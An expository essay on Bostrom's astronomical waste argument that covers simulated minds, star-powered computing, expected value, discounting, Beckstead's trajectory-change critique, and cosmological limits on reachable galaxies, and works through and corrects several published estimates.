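# Astronomical waste and the value of computing resources for simulated minds

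## What a simulated mind is and what could be wasted

Astronomical waste is the loss of worthwhile lives from leaving the universe's energy and matter unused. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) introduced the phrase in *Astronomical Waste*, a paper in *Utilitas*. He reasoned that stars could power computers and computers could run minds, so lives are lost every year that starlight goes unused. The argument uses numbers from astronomy, computing and neuroscience, and its conclusion depends on moral philosophy.

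The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, and almost all of that light misses the planets and escapes into interstellar space. A civilisation with the means could catch it with a swarm of orbiting solar collectors and use the power to run computers. Bostrom used estimates of 10^42 computing steps per second for computers powered by one star and about 10^17 or less for one human brain. At those rates, a single star could run about 10^25 human-like minds at the same time, compared with the roughly 8 × 10^9 people alive today.

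### Powers of ten and operations per second

The number 10^42 is a one followed by forty-two zeros. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, which scientists call an order of magnitude. Multiplying two such numbers means adding their exponents, and dividing them means subtracting, so 10^42 divided by 10^17 is 10^25. 10^42 is a hundred thousand times 10^37, although the two look similar in this notation. Large mistakes can look small too, though some are harmless. If a brain needed a thousand times more computing than Bostrom allowed, the star would run 10^22 minds, still more than a trillion for every person now alive.

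An operation is one elementary step of computation, such as adding two numbers, and engineers rate machines by how many they perform per second. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) used as a benchmark the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer, which performed a billion (10^9) operations per second. A good phone today performs roughly a thousand times as many, and the largest supercomputers passed 10^18 in 2022. The star-powered machine would equal 10^24 of the largest supercomputers of 2022. One machine's operation may do several times the work of another's, but that difference hardly matters when the machines are twenty-four orders of magnitude apart.

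### Minds that run on computers

A simulated mind, often called a "digital mind", is a mind that a computer produces by running a program. It might copy a particular human being, or engineers might design it from scratch. Either kind is possible only if minds are substrate-independent, meaning that a mind can exist in any material that carries out the right processes. Philosophers dispute this thesis, and Bostrom assumes it in his figure for computers.

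Brain emulation is the version that researchers have described in most detail. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a particular brain, building a software model of its structure, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. They thought this would require an inventory of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not an understanding of how the brain thinks. Similarly, a programmer can emulate an old games console on a laptop by reproducing what the chips do, without knowing anything about the games.

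Sandberg and Bostrom also gave strict definitions of simulation and emulation. Let a system have a state x(t), a rule f that turns the current state and input into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into output. A second system simulates the first if the same input yields the same output, within some tolerance. It emulates the first if it also updates its state by f, though the states may be labelled differently. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so no copy would track its original for long. They therefore suggested a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

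An emulation must reproduce the brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may write like the diarist and express the same opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, it will probably invent something. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. In this field's vocabulary, the diary model is a simulation but not an emulation. The phrase "simulated mind" uses the word differently. It covers both emulations and newly designed minds, and it implies that a mind is present, which good imitation does not establish.

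Nobody has come close to emulating a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* covers animals with neuron counts from about 300 in the worm *C. elegans* to about 140,000 in a fruit fly, 70 million in a mouse and 86 billion in a human. In 2026 enthusiasts got excited about a newly released wiring map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, and there were many reports that virtual flies could now play video games, including Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in Mineault's title, which seemed to play a rhythm game, worked on only one track and made little use of what was in front of it. Mineault concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. In *A connectomics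 milestone*, Google Research also describes modelling the human brain as out of reach.

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that most wiring maps contain little information about the molecules that set the strength of each connection. They also note that no method has yet recorded every spike of more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once.

A working emulation would need surroundings as well as a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom describe three programs that exchange signals. The brain emulator sends the commands that would have gone to the muscles. A body simulator converts these into movements of a virtual body, and an environment simulator works out what has changed around that body and returns the resulting sights, sounds and pressures. A mind lives in a virtual environment when it acts and senses through this loop. When it reaches for a cup, the program supplies the feel of the cup.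 A robot body could replace the virtual one. A human-like mind seems to need some kind of body in the long run, since people deprived of sensation or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days.

Simulating a person's surroundings might take more computing resources than simulating the mind. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, allowed a thousand times as much memory for a person's body and immediate environment as for the brain, and remarked that an artificial intelligence could do without the body. Bostrom supposed that the environment would add little. Both could be right, because Moravec was counting storage and Bostrom was counting processing.

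A computer can also run the same mind fast or slowly. In Moravec's 1989 article, a patient whose mind has just moved into a machine turns up a control to think a thousand times faster. At that rate, a year of experience would pass in under nine hours. It therefore makes sense to count in subjective life-years, meaning years as the mind experiences them, however long the computer takes. Doubling the speed doubles the operations per second but doesn't change the operations per subjective year.

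### Terms for judging outcomes

Bostrom's argument doesn't require any of this to happen soon, because it concerns what a much more advanced civilisation could do. Technological maturity is the state in which a civilisation has nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, which includes a world where people survive but can never recover their prospects.

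Because no one knows which future will come about, the argument also relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving a thousand people, for example, has an expected value of ten lives saved.

Two views about population will recur. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, whoever has it, so an additional happy person makes the world better. On the person-affecting view, only the well-being of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, so creating happy people is not in itself a gain. An empty galaxy that could have held trillions of happy people is an immense loss on the total view, but on the person-affecting view it is a loss only to the extent that someone who exists, or will exist anyway, misses out.

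### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

Nobody can recover light that a star has radiated into empty space. A civilisation that starts to expand a century late loses a century of output from every star it would otherwise have been using. Bostrom calls this loss from delay astronomical waste. The losses add up across the reachable universe, meaning the galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could still reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of space.

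A civilisation might also never expand, because it dies out or is permanently confined. Or it might expand but misuse the resources it reaches, for instance by filling galaxies with machines that feel nothing or with minds that suffer. Either way, most or all of what the future could have held would be lost, and this is called astronomical stakes.

Writers often confuse the loss from delay with the loss from failure. Contributors to the *Astronomical waste* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, collected several examples. In one, the researcher Carl Shulman used "astronomical waste" for the value that would be lost if an asteroid wiped out humanity, which is a loss from failure. The contributors suggest using separate expressions for the two losses. The confusion is understandable because Bostrom's title and opening pages concern delay, while he concludes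 that avoiding existential catastrophe matters far more. On another EA Forum page, contributors contrast "where we end up" with "how fast we get there".

The same contributors roughly estimate the losses from delay and from existential risk. Because the universe is on the order of ten billion years old, they would not expect its usable resources to decay by much more than one part in ten billion per year, and the astronomical evidence seems consistent with this. At that rate, ten years of delay would lose about a billionth of the attainable value. If the same ten years carry a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk is a thousandth of the attainable value, a million times the loss from delay.

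The first of these figures is closer to an educated guess than a measurement. But even if it were too low by a factor of a thousand, the loss from the risk would still be a thousand times the loss from the delay. The 0.1 percent is only an illustration; on these assumptions, the two losses are equal when the risk for the decade is one in a billion. The comparison leaves out how much of either loss anyone could prevent, and a decision would depend on that.

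### Where the idea came from

The idea of using all of a star's light is older than the idea of running minds on it. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, proposed that astronomers look for the waste heat of civilisations that had enclosed their stars. He used our own solar system to show that enclosing a star was not absurd. Growth of one percent a year multiplies an economy a trillionfold in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun radiates in 800 years, and Jupiter's mass, spread around the Sun at twice the Earth's distance, would form a layer two to three metres thick.

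Dyson had a habitat in mind. The astronomer Jason Wright recounts in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) that readers pictured a solid ball, and Dyson had to explain that he meant a swarm of separate objects in independent orbits. Wright adds that Dyson credited the original idea to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937). Robert Bradbury later adapted the habitat into a computer called a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested Dyson spheres that would use as much of the star's light as possible for calculation.

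Moravec's 1989 article describes a robot surgeon that models a patient's brain layer by layer, checks each layer against the living tissue, and removes the tissue once the two agree. Three years later, he estimated how many people the solar system could hold as data. He assumed 10^56 atoms and 100 atoms per bit, which gives 10^54 bits. He estimated that a person and their surroundings need 10^18 bits, so a city of a million people needs 10^24, and the solar system has room for 10^30 such cities. He then multiplied by 10^11 stars in a galaxy and 10^11 galaxies and reported 10^51 cities for the visible universe, but the correct product is 10^52.

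That slip hardly matters, but the sum has a more serious limitation. It is an estimate of how many people a civilisation could store, and we can infer little from it about how many the civilisation could keep running. Nearly all of those atoms are in the Sun, so a civilisation that used them for memory would have no sunlight to power the machine.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković estimated the loss from delay in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002). Observations had recently suggested that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which limits what any civilisation can ever reach, and he argued that this was a reason to start early. His estimate used the light of 10^12 suns, roughly the output of our local supercluster of galaxies, over a hundred years. Processing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's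 constant; for erasing a bit, this minimum is called the Landauer limit. At the temperature of deep space, a century of that starlight would be enough to process about 5 × 10^70 bits. Ćirković assumed that a civilisation could use a tenth of this and divided by Dyson's figure of 10^23 bits per human being, which gave 5 × 10^46 lifetimes lost for each century of delay.

The last division looks wrong. Dyson's figure of 10^23 bits, from a 1979 paper, is for a single moment of human awareness lasting about a second, so the result is a number of seconds of experience rather than lives. An eighty-year life has about 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, which reduces the figure to about 2 × 10^37 lives per century.

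Ćirković's paper and an early version of Bostrom's appeared in June 2002 as the first two contributions to an online symposium of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the journal's editor announced in Walker (2002), *Practical Cosmology Symposium*. In the version that *Utilitas* published the following year, Bostrom opened with Ćirković's estimate but set it aside for another reason, because it assumed that a civilisation could put all the lost entropy to productive use, which no known technology comes close to doing. He based his own estimates on numbers of stars and computers instead.

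## Bostrom's 2003 argument, step by step

Bostrom drew two conclusions, one about what is lost through delay and the other about the greater importance of safety. He wrote in continuous prose, but numbering the steps helps because a reader can accept or reject each one separately.

### Premises and conclusions

1. A civilisation from Earth could eventually use the resources of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It has about 10^13 stars, and until we use them, they go to waste.
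2. Each star could power about 10^42 operations per second, using technology for which engineers have already made a strong case.
3. A human-like mind in a convincing environment needs about 10^17 operations per second or fewer.
4. Minds that run on computers would have experiences like ours.
5. Their lives would be worth living.
6. Additional worthwhile lives make the world better.
7. The value of those lives adds up across people, and it doesn't shrink because the lives come later.
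8. Therefore, each century of delay loses the value of about 10^38 human lives.
9. An existential catastrophe would forfeit nearly everything that these resources could ever support.
10. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could change the date of colonisation by years or decades.
11. People today can change the probability of an existential catastrophe.
12. Therefore, anyone who wants to maximise total well-being should put reducing that probability far ahead of speed.

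Steps 8 and 12 are the conclusions, and the other ten are premises.

The first premise includes a claim about other civilisations, because delay wastes a star only if no other civilisation would have made good use of it. The supercluster holds only a small part of the resources a civilisation could colonise, but Bostrom thought it was big enough to make his point. He added that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that no other civilisation will reach much of it first. Ćirković assumed that ours is the first technological civilisation in the supercluster.

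Bostrom described simulated minds whose experiences would be indistinguishable from ours, but offered little support for this premise. Contributors to the EA Forum page openly state the underlying assumption that consciousness, and whatever else about a brain matters morally, depends on the brain's functional organisation.

Bostrom briefly defended the premise about worthwhile lives. People commonly suppose that even present-day lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle a supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But it might not choose to do so.

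### From stars to lives

Multiplying 10^13 stars by 10^42 operations per second gives 10^55 operations per second for the whole supercluster. Each mind needs 10^17 operations per second, so 10^38 minds could run at once. If they run at human speed and a life lasts about a century, a century's delay loses 10^38 lives. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss per second is about 3 × 10^28 lives, which Bostrom rounded up to 10^29. The running speed doesn't affect the total, because faster minds need proportionally more computing.

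The first two numbers may be inconsistent. Ćirković gives the supercluster's total light as several times 10^12 suns, so its 10^13 stars must be dimmer than the Sun on average. If the figure of 10^42 operations assumes a star as bright as the Sun, the true total is a few times smaller than Bostrom's, but this doesn't affect the argument.

Bostrom also gave a version that doesn't require computers to run minds. It assumes that 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star, slightly more than live on Earth now. The supercluster could then hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose about 3 × 10^13 lives, which Bostrom gave as over ten trillion. This loss is 10^15 times smaller than in the computer version, but the argument no longer depends on how much computing power is available, how much computation a mind requires, or whether a program can have experiences, so someone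 who is certain that no program could ever feel anything can still accept it.

A star would supply far more energy than those people would need. If each of them used ten kilowatts, about what an American uses today, the population around a star would need 10^14 watts, less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. They would also need somewhere to live, and Bostrom did not estimate how much building this would take.

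Both versions are far below Ćirković's estimate of 5 × 10^46 lives per century. Bostrom set that estimate aside because he wanted a lower bound that the true loss would very likely exceed, and such a bound shouldn't depend on machines that nobody knows how to build. Bostrom's complaint that Ćirković used all the lost entropy was slightly unfair, since Ćirković counted only a tenth, but using even a tenth is far beyond any known technology.

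Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from a confusion between seconds and lifetimes. Once that is corrected, Ćirković's figure is about 2 × 10^37 lives per century, which is lower than Bostrom's. If one operation handles roughly one bit, Ćirković assumed about 10^5 times as much computing as Bostrom did, but he also used 10^23 bits for each second of human experience, a million times Bostrom's 10^17 operations. The 10^23 figure is so high because it reflects all the heat a human body gives off, most of which has nothing to do with thinking.

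The uncorrected number still appears in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the scholar Phil Torres. It gives the loss as "likely on the order of" 10^46 lives and treats Bostrom's 10^38 as too conservative. The correction removes the support for that claim, although there are later, larger estimates that rest on other grounds.

### Which values the argument needs

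Bostrom addressed the argument to utilitarians, but some non-utilitarians could also accept its premises about value. He mentions flourishing, meaningful relationships, noble character, individual expression and aesthetic appreciation as things besides pleasure that might make a life go well, and the argument works with any of them. It does require that a person's welfare not count for less merely because many other happy people exist or because it comes later.

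Bostrom thought both requirements could be looser. If variety is part of what makes a world good, that part would grow more and more slowly, because the second trillion lives would probably add less variety than the first. The conclusion still holds as long as some significant part of the good grows in proportion to the number of lives. Even if only a thousandth of each life's value added up this way, a century's delay would lose the equivalent of 10^35 lives.

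Bostrom also said that the argument could accommodate some discounting of the future. But the discount rate would have to be tiny or fall towards zero. At a constant one percent a year, which is low by the standards of economics, 10^38 lives 9,000 years from now count for less than one life today. Settling the supercluster would take far longer than 9,000 years, since light takes on the order of a hundred million years to cross it.

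There are good reasons not to discount well-being at all. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, goes through the usual grounds for discounting:

- Economists discount money partly because people in the future will probably be richer and get less from each dollar. This doesn't apply when one is counting well-being directly.
- People may be impatient about their own rewards, but experiments suggest that they are roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits to others.
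- Future benefits may never arrive, because humanity may not survive. This is a good reason to give them less weight, but one can include it as a probability instead of building it into a fixed rate.

Bostrom notes that utilitarians may have to compromise on discounting if our actions could affect infinitely many people, but sets that possibility aside. Ord considers only finite futures here.

Person-affecting views reject the premise that extra lives make the world better. Bostrom discusses those views separately and gives speed more weight there, because people now alive would have to survive long enough to benefit.

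### Why safety comes before speed

The first conclusion seems to be an argument for hurrying. Ord suggests that bringing all of human progress forward by a year might take a year's effort from everyone alive. At that rate, a one-second advance would take about 250 person-years of work and, on Bostrom's figures, gain some 3 × 10^28 lives, which hardly any charity could match.

Bostrom saw that this reasoning leaves out the chance that colonisation never happens. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying colonisation by over 10 million years. He didn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct.

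Suppose that the stars remain usable for T years and that a civilisation using them produces v units of value per year. If humanity has a probability p of becoming such a civilisation, the expected value of the future is p × v × T. Adding one percentage point to p adds 0.01 × v × T. A delay of d years loses at most v × d, and somewhat less if humanity might not survive anyway. The gain equals this maximum loss when d = 0.01 × T. If T is a billion years, d is 10 million years. Galaxies last for several billion years, so Bostrom could say "over" 10 million.

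The rate v cancels out, so the figure of 10^38 lives per century does not affect the ranking of safety above speed. The ranking would be the same for the biological version, or for a far smaller civilisation that lasted as long. The figure matters when someone compares either goal with a more ordinary one, such as curing a disease.

One hidden assumption in the calculation is that the end date stays the same when the start date moves. Ord examines this by plotting the value of civilisation at each moment as a curve, so that the area under the curve is the total value of the future. Suppose we bring all progress forward by d years. If something external ends civilisation, such as the stars burning out, we lose d years at today's level and gain d years at the final level. The benefit is (v_final − v_now) × d. But if a dangerous technology of our own ends civilisation, the end also comes d years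 sooner. We then lose d years at today's level and gain nothing, so speed has no value and the case for safety is even stronger.

Ord reads Bostrom as describing a head start that lasts until civilisation reaches its full size and does not affect how the stars eventually burn out. This gives almost the same result as a fixed end date.

Another assumption is that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. This assumption hardly affects the result. Ord calculates that if a tenth of the value remained, preventing the catastrophe would be worth only 10 percent less.

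Whether waiting is safe matters much more. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* gives the traditional figure for the risk of extinction from a large asteroid as about one in 100 million per year, which adds up to nearly 10 percent over 10 million years. A civilisation that waited on Earth that long to gain one percentage point of safety would lose more than nine points to asteroids, unless it learned to deflect them.

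If r is the yearly risk that a delay adds, and humanity's chances are otherwise good, the delay that one percentage point is worth becomes roughly 0.01 ÷ (1/T + r). The results vary enormously:

| Usable time | Added risk per year of waiting | Delay worth one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion years | none | 100 million years |
| 1 billion years | none | 10 million years |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 100 million | about 900,000 years |
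| 1 billion years | 1 in 10,000 | about 100 years |

The last row uses the risk level from the EA Forum's illustration, 0.1 percent per decade. At that level, a 50-year delay that reduced other risks by one percentage point would still be worthwhile, but a 200-year delay would not. Bostrom's 10 million years is therefore best read as a statement about the loss from wasted starlight, not as a recommendation to wait that long.

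Bostrom also claimed, a little too strongly, that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of colonisation would outweigh any effect on its timing. With a billion usable years, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million of the future, so a change in probability smaller than that would not outweigh the delay. Nobody could measure an effect that small, so someone choosing between projects would have to guess how each one changes the probability, and could easily get the direction wrong.

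It's also unclear whether faster progress makes humanity safer. Contributors to the EA Forum page argue that most existential risk comes from new technologies, so speeding up technology changes the risk, and that this effect matters far more than any reduction in waste. Ćirković argues for haste because civilisations that haven't spread into space are more vulnerable to existential risks of all sorts, so postponing colonisation would lose even more than he estimates. Both could be right about different technologies. A self-sufficient settlement on another planet would protect humanity against an asteroid, but earlier access to engineered pathogens could bring a catastrophe closer.

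Ord similarly argues that moving all progress forward by the same amount of time is unlikely to be as valuable as reducing existential risk. If humanity lasts a million years, a typical lifespan for a species, he finds that a one-year advance is worth about as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of surviving near-term risks, and he thinks the latter is much easier to achieve. But real progress is uneven. Advancing defensive technologies or collective wisdom ahead of other things could reduce existential risk, and Ord thinks such effects could dominate the long-term value of progress.

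### Beckstead's adjustment

Bostrom compared making the future happen sooner with making it more likely to happen, but one could also try to make it better. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead said that Bostrom's reasoning gives no special priority to reducing existential risk over other ways of improving the long-term future.

Beckstead uses the term "trajectory change" for anything that alters the course of civilisation, as opposed to helping someone in the short run or speeding up development. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme example, and losing a dolphin species that people loved would be a much smaller one.

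He illustrates the difference between speed and trajectory with the light bulb and the US Constitution. If Thomas Edison hadn't invented the light bulb, someone else would have later, so Edison mostly made it arrive sooner. But a different group could easily have written a different constitution, and the actual one has shaped American government ever since and is hard to change.

Beckstead accepts that humanity's long-term potential matters most, and he finds Bostrom's case for putting existential risk above speed somewhat plausible. He objects to the last step. Even if some of our actions reduce existential risk, it doesn't follow that we should choose actions mainly by how much they reduce it, because other trajectory changes might do more good for the same effort. He therefore proposes the weaker conclusion that what is best to do depends primarily on how we expect our actions to change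 humanity's development trajectory.

Ord gives an example in which humanity's chance of surviving near-term risks rises from 80 to 81 percent. This multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, or 1.0125. Making every future year 1.25 percent better would multiply it by the same amount. Both benefits grow with the future's length and average quality, so the prospect of an astronomically large future is no reason to prefer one over the other.

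Beckstead (2014), in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, argued that the importance of shaping the long-term future grows roughly in proportion to the expected number of future people, so even a very small improvement could be worth a great deal. On Bostrom's figures, a change in social norms that made the future one millionth better would add the equivalent of 10^32 lives per century.

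Beckstead agrees that preventing extinction would be far better than making the future a millionth better. But he points out that a bigger problem isn't always a better one to work on, because it also matters how much effort each problem already gets and how much difference more effort would make.

Beckstead sent his argument to Bostrom before publishing it, and included Bostrom's reply below the post. Bostrom first jokes that a philosopher can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, eventually arriving at "do what is best", which helps no one. He then points out that existential catastrophe already covers many trajectory changes, since it includes becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state.

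Bostrom's main defence is that possible futures may fall into two groups, very good and very bad. Extinction either happens or it doesn't, and many civilisations that are good enough might gradually approach the best possible course wherever they start. If so, preventing catastrophe achieves most of what can be achieved, and smaller improvements will come in time. He conceded that the concept would be less useful if many equally plausible futures covered every degree of goodness between the extremes.

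Beckstead agreed that this is a key question. But he thought the astronomical waste argument alone can't show that existential risk deserves priority unless we can be highly confident that surviving civilisations converge on something close to the best outcome. This seems right, since nobody has observed a civilisation over such a period and we have little basis for high confidence either way.

A more practical objection is that smaller improvements may not last. Ord points out that an improvement is permanent in the relevant sense only if it would never have happened otherwise. If people would have made the same improvement a century later, making it now gains only a century, and the argument about speed applies to it, much as it does to the light bulb. Preventing extinction doesn't have this problem because nobody can undo extinction. Ord thinks the best candidates among other changes are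 those made just before something is lastingly settled. For example, the values that guide humanity might become fixed at some point, and someone might be able to improve them beforehand.

Beckstead's historical examples do little to answer this objection. The US Constitution has lasted for less than 250 years, which is about a four-millionth of a billion years. He also mentions the QWERTY keyboard, which survives because people learned it on typewriters and it's convenient to share one layout. These cases show that accidental choices can persist for centuries, but they are weak evidence that anything we choose now, short of a catastrophe, will still matter in a million years.

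Beckstead also argues that people can study specific catastrophes and plan against them, but can rarely predict which events will change the course of history in smaller ways. He thinks this favours broad efforts, such as improving education, parenting, science and political systems, although he doesn't regard the question as settled. Unpredictable effects can be bad as well as good, so someone who supports broad efforts on these grounds needs a reason to expect that better-educated or better-governed people will leave a better future on average. Beckstead believes they would, but admits that estimating the size of such effects "seems extremely challenging".

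Bostrom's reply is compatible with broad efforts. In 2013 he had proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. He told Beckstead that this rule is neutral between direct measures, such as asteroid defence, and indirect ones. He also suggested that both of them could support the goal of a future civilisation that can be trusted to work out what is valuable, and to find fair compromises where it can't.

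## How much computing the reachable universe could supply

Bostrom's 2003 estimate covered a single supercluster and assumed fairly modest computers. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he counted all the stars that a civilisation from Earth could ever reach, assumed computers close to the limits of physics, and arrived at about 10^85 operations. He used the same method as in 2003, but totalled the operations over the stars' whole lifetimes instead of a century.

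### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Distant galaxies are moving away from us because the space in between is expanding. A spacecraft can reach one only if it crosses the gap faster than the gap widens. The expansion is also accelerating, which astronomers attribute to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space.

Cosmologists describe the expansion with a scale factor, a(t), which is the size of a large distance at time t relative to its size today. They also use a kind of map, called comoving coordinates, on which galaxies keep roughly the same positions while the scale of the map changes. In a short time dt, light crosses a real distance of c × dt, where c is the speed of light, but on the map it advances only c × dt / a(t). The farthest it can ever get is the sum of all these steps, from now to the infinite future:

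R = ∫ c dt / a(t)

If a(t) grows fast enough, the sum is finite even over infinite time. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, reports that a(t) will double every 12 billion years in the long run. At that rate, light would advance about 8.7 billion light years on the map in the first 12 billion years, then half as far in each 12 billion years as in the previous 12 billion, and would never get past 17.3 billion light years. The actual limit is 16.5 billion light years, slightly lower because space is still growing at a higher percentage rate than it will in the long run.

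Ord calls everything inside this limit the "affectable universe". It contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe, and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the limit at a redshift of about 1.8, meaning that light from there has stretched to 2.8 times its original wavelength by the time it reaches us. Most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are beyond it, so nobody on Earth will ever see them as they are today. Gravity holds the Milky Way and 54 neighbours together in the Local Group, so expansion won't separate them. In about 150 billion years, they will be the only galaxies we can still reach.

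All this assumes that the density of dark energy stays constant as space expands. Ord describes the alternatives using w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if the density is constant. If w is between −1 and −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If it is above −1/3, a civilisation could reach an unlimited number of galaxies, and if it is below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10 percent of −1. In 2024 and 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument found tentative evidence that dark energy is weakening. If it kept weakening, more galaxies would be reachable than estimated here.

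### How far a spacecraft could get

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated the reach of probes that coast after launch. These probes gradually lose speed relative to their surroundings, because each galaxy they pass is moving away from the launch point. Ord calculated the reach of craft that keep their speed up, for example by stopping at galaxies along the way and launching again. A craft that maintains a given fraction of light speed can travel that same fraction of the distance light could.

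| Speed, as a share of light speed | Reach if coasting (billion light years) | Bright galaxies within that reach | Reach at constant speed (billion light years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 116 million | 8.3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 762 million | 13.2 |
| 99% | 13.3 | 4.13 billion | 16.3 |

Because volume grows with the cube of distance, a craft's speed strongly affects how many galaxies it can reach. At half light speed, a craft that maintains its speed travels about twice as far as one that coasts, so it can reach about eight times as many galaxies.

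The EA Forum contributor Pablo (2022) gives Bostrom's estimate as 10^18 reachable stars when travelling at half the speed of light and 10^20 at 99 percent. Both figures look low, because Armstrong and Sandberg's counts of reachable galaxies imply roughly 3 × 10^19 and 10^21 stars at those speeds. This assumes about 3 × 10^11 stars per bright galaxy, based on their estimates of 5 × 10^22 stars and 1.7 × 10^11 bright galaxies in the visible universe. *A Map of the Universe* gives a figure similar to the higher count, 2 × 10^21, for all the stars that our radio signals will ever pass.

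Launching the probes would take surprisingly little energy. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a 30-gram payload that lands on an asteroid, copies itself, and eventually builds everything else. With the fission rocket needed to slow it down from half the speed of light on arrival, each probe would have a launch mass of 35 tonnes. Sending two to each of the 116 million galaxies would take the Sun's entire output for about half an hour, even with large losses in collecting the energy and launching the probes. The six hours in their paper's title are for fusion-powered probes traveling at 80 percent of the speed of light, the option that needs the most energy.

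Nobody knows how to build a 30-gram machine that can do this. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak, but an acorn doesn't start from bare rock. They also calculate that a 500-tonne payload, based on a detailed design from 1980, would raise the energy needed from six hours of the Sun's output to 11,400 years of it, which is still very little for a project of this kind. They admit that they may have assumed too efficient a fission rocket. At 99 percent of light speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would hit with the energy of a grenade, so they allow 40 probes per galaxy in the hope that one gets through.

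Ord calculates that a civilisation travelling at light speed, or at a constant fraction of it, would reach half of the galaxies within its range in 30 billion years and 99 percent of them in 100 billion. Many of today's stars will have burned out by then, but most should remain, since the smallest ones shine for trillions of years, and new ones will still be forming.

### What a year of delay costs

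The limit of the reachable universe moves inward by about one light year every year, and about three galaxies pass out of reach for good. This loss amounts to thousands of stars every second, but only about one part in 5 billion of what is reachable each year. At this pace, losing 1 percent takes 50 million years, and a billion years of delay would reduce what is reachable by only about 20 percent.

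Ord remarks that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in 5 billion. A third of that improvement would be enough, because the reachable volume depends on the cube of the speed.

These figures change the estimate of how long a delay one percentage point of safety justifies. Let p be the probability that humanity gets to use these galaxies. Raising p by 0.01 makes up for losing a fraction 0.01 / (p + 0.01) of them. If p is close to 1, that fraction is about 1 percent, which corresponds to a delay of about 50 million years. If p is 0.5, it is about 2 percent, or 100 million years.

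Bostrom's estimate that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years counted only unused starlight. A civilisation that waits also loses galaxies as they move out of reach. If the stars are usable for a billion years, each year of delay loses one part in a billion from starlight and one part in 5 billion from galaxies, so a percentage point is worth a delay of about 8 million years when p is close to 1. If the stars are usable for ten billion years, it is worth about 33 million.

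Ord suspects that the lost starlight hardly matters, because stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into light, while matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy. The 50 million year figure is better for a civilisation that could use this energy. Any risk from waiting itself would shorten these delays, possibly by a lot.

### How much computing one star could power

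Armstrong and Sandberg describe how a civilisation could build a Dyson swarm out of Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface powers machines that mine it, launch the material into orbit and turn it into more collectors. These beam energy back to speed up the mining. Each cycle takes five years. Because growth is exponential, the whole planet is gone after 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to surround the Sun, at Mercury's distance, with iron half a millimetre thick. They assume fully automated factories that can copy themselves, which nobody has built.

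The swarm could supply up to 3.8 × 10^26 watts. How much computing this allows depends on the Landauer limit, the minimum energy of kT ln 2 for erasing a bit. Erasing a bit puts it in the same state whether it held a 0 or a 1. The lost distinction can't simply disappear, and it ends up as disorder in the surroundings, usually as heat. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the cost is

1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

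Dividing the Sun's output by this gives about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second.

The machine must also get rid of its heat. A shell that radiates the Sun's whole output at 300 kelvin has to be about 1.7 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. At Mercury's distance, its temperature would be about 630 kelvin, and the limit on its computing speed would be half as high.

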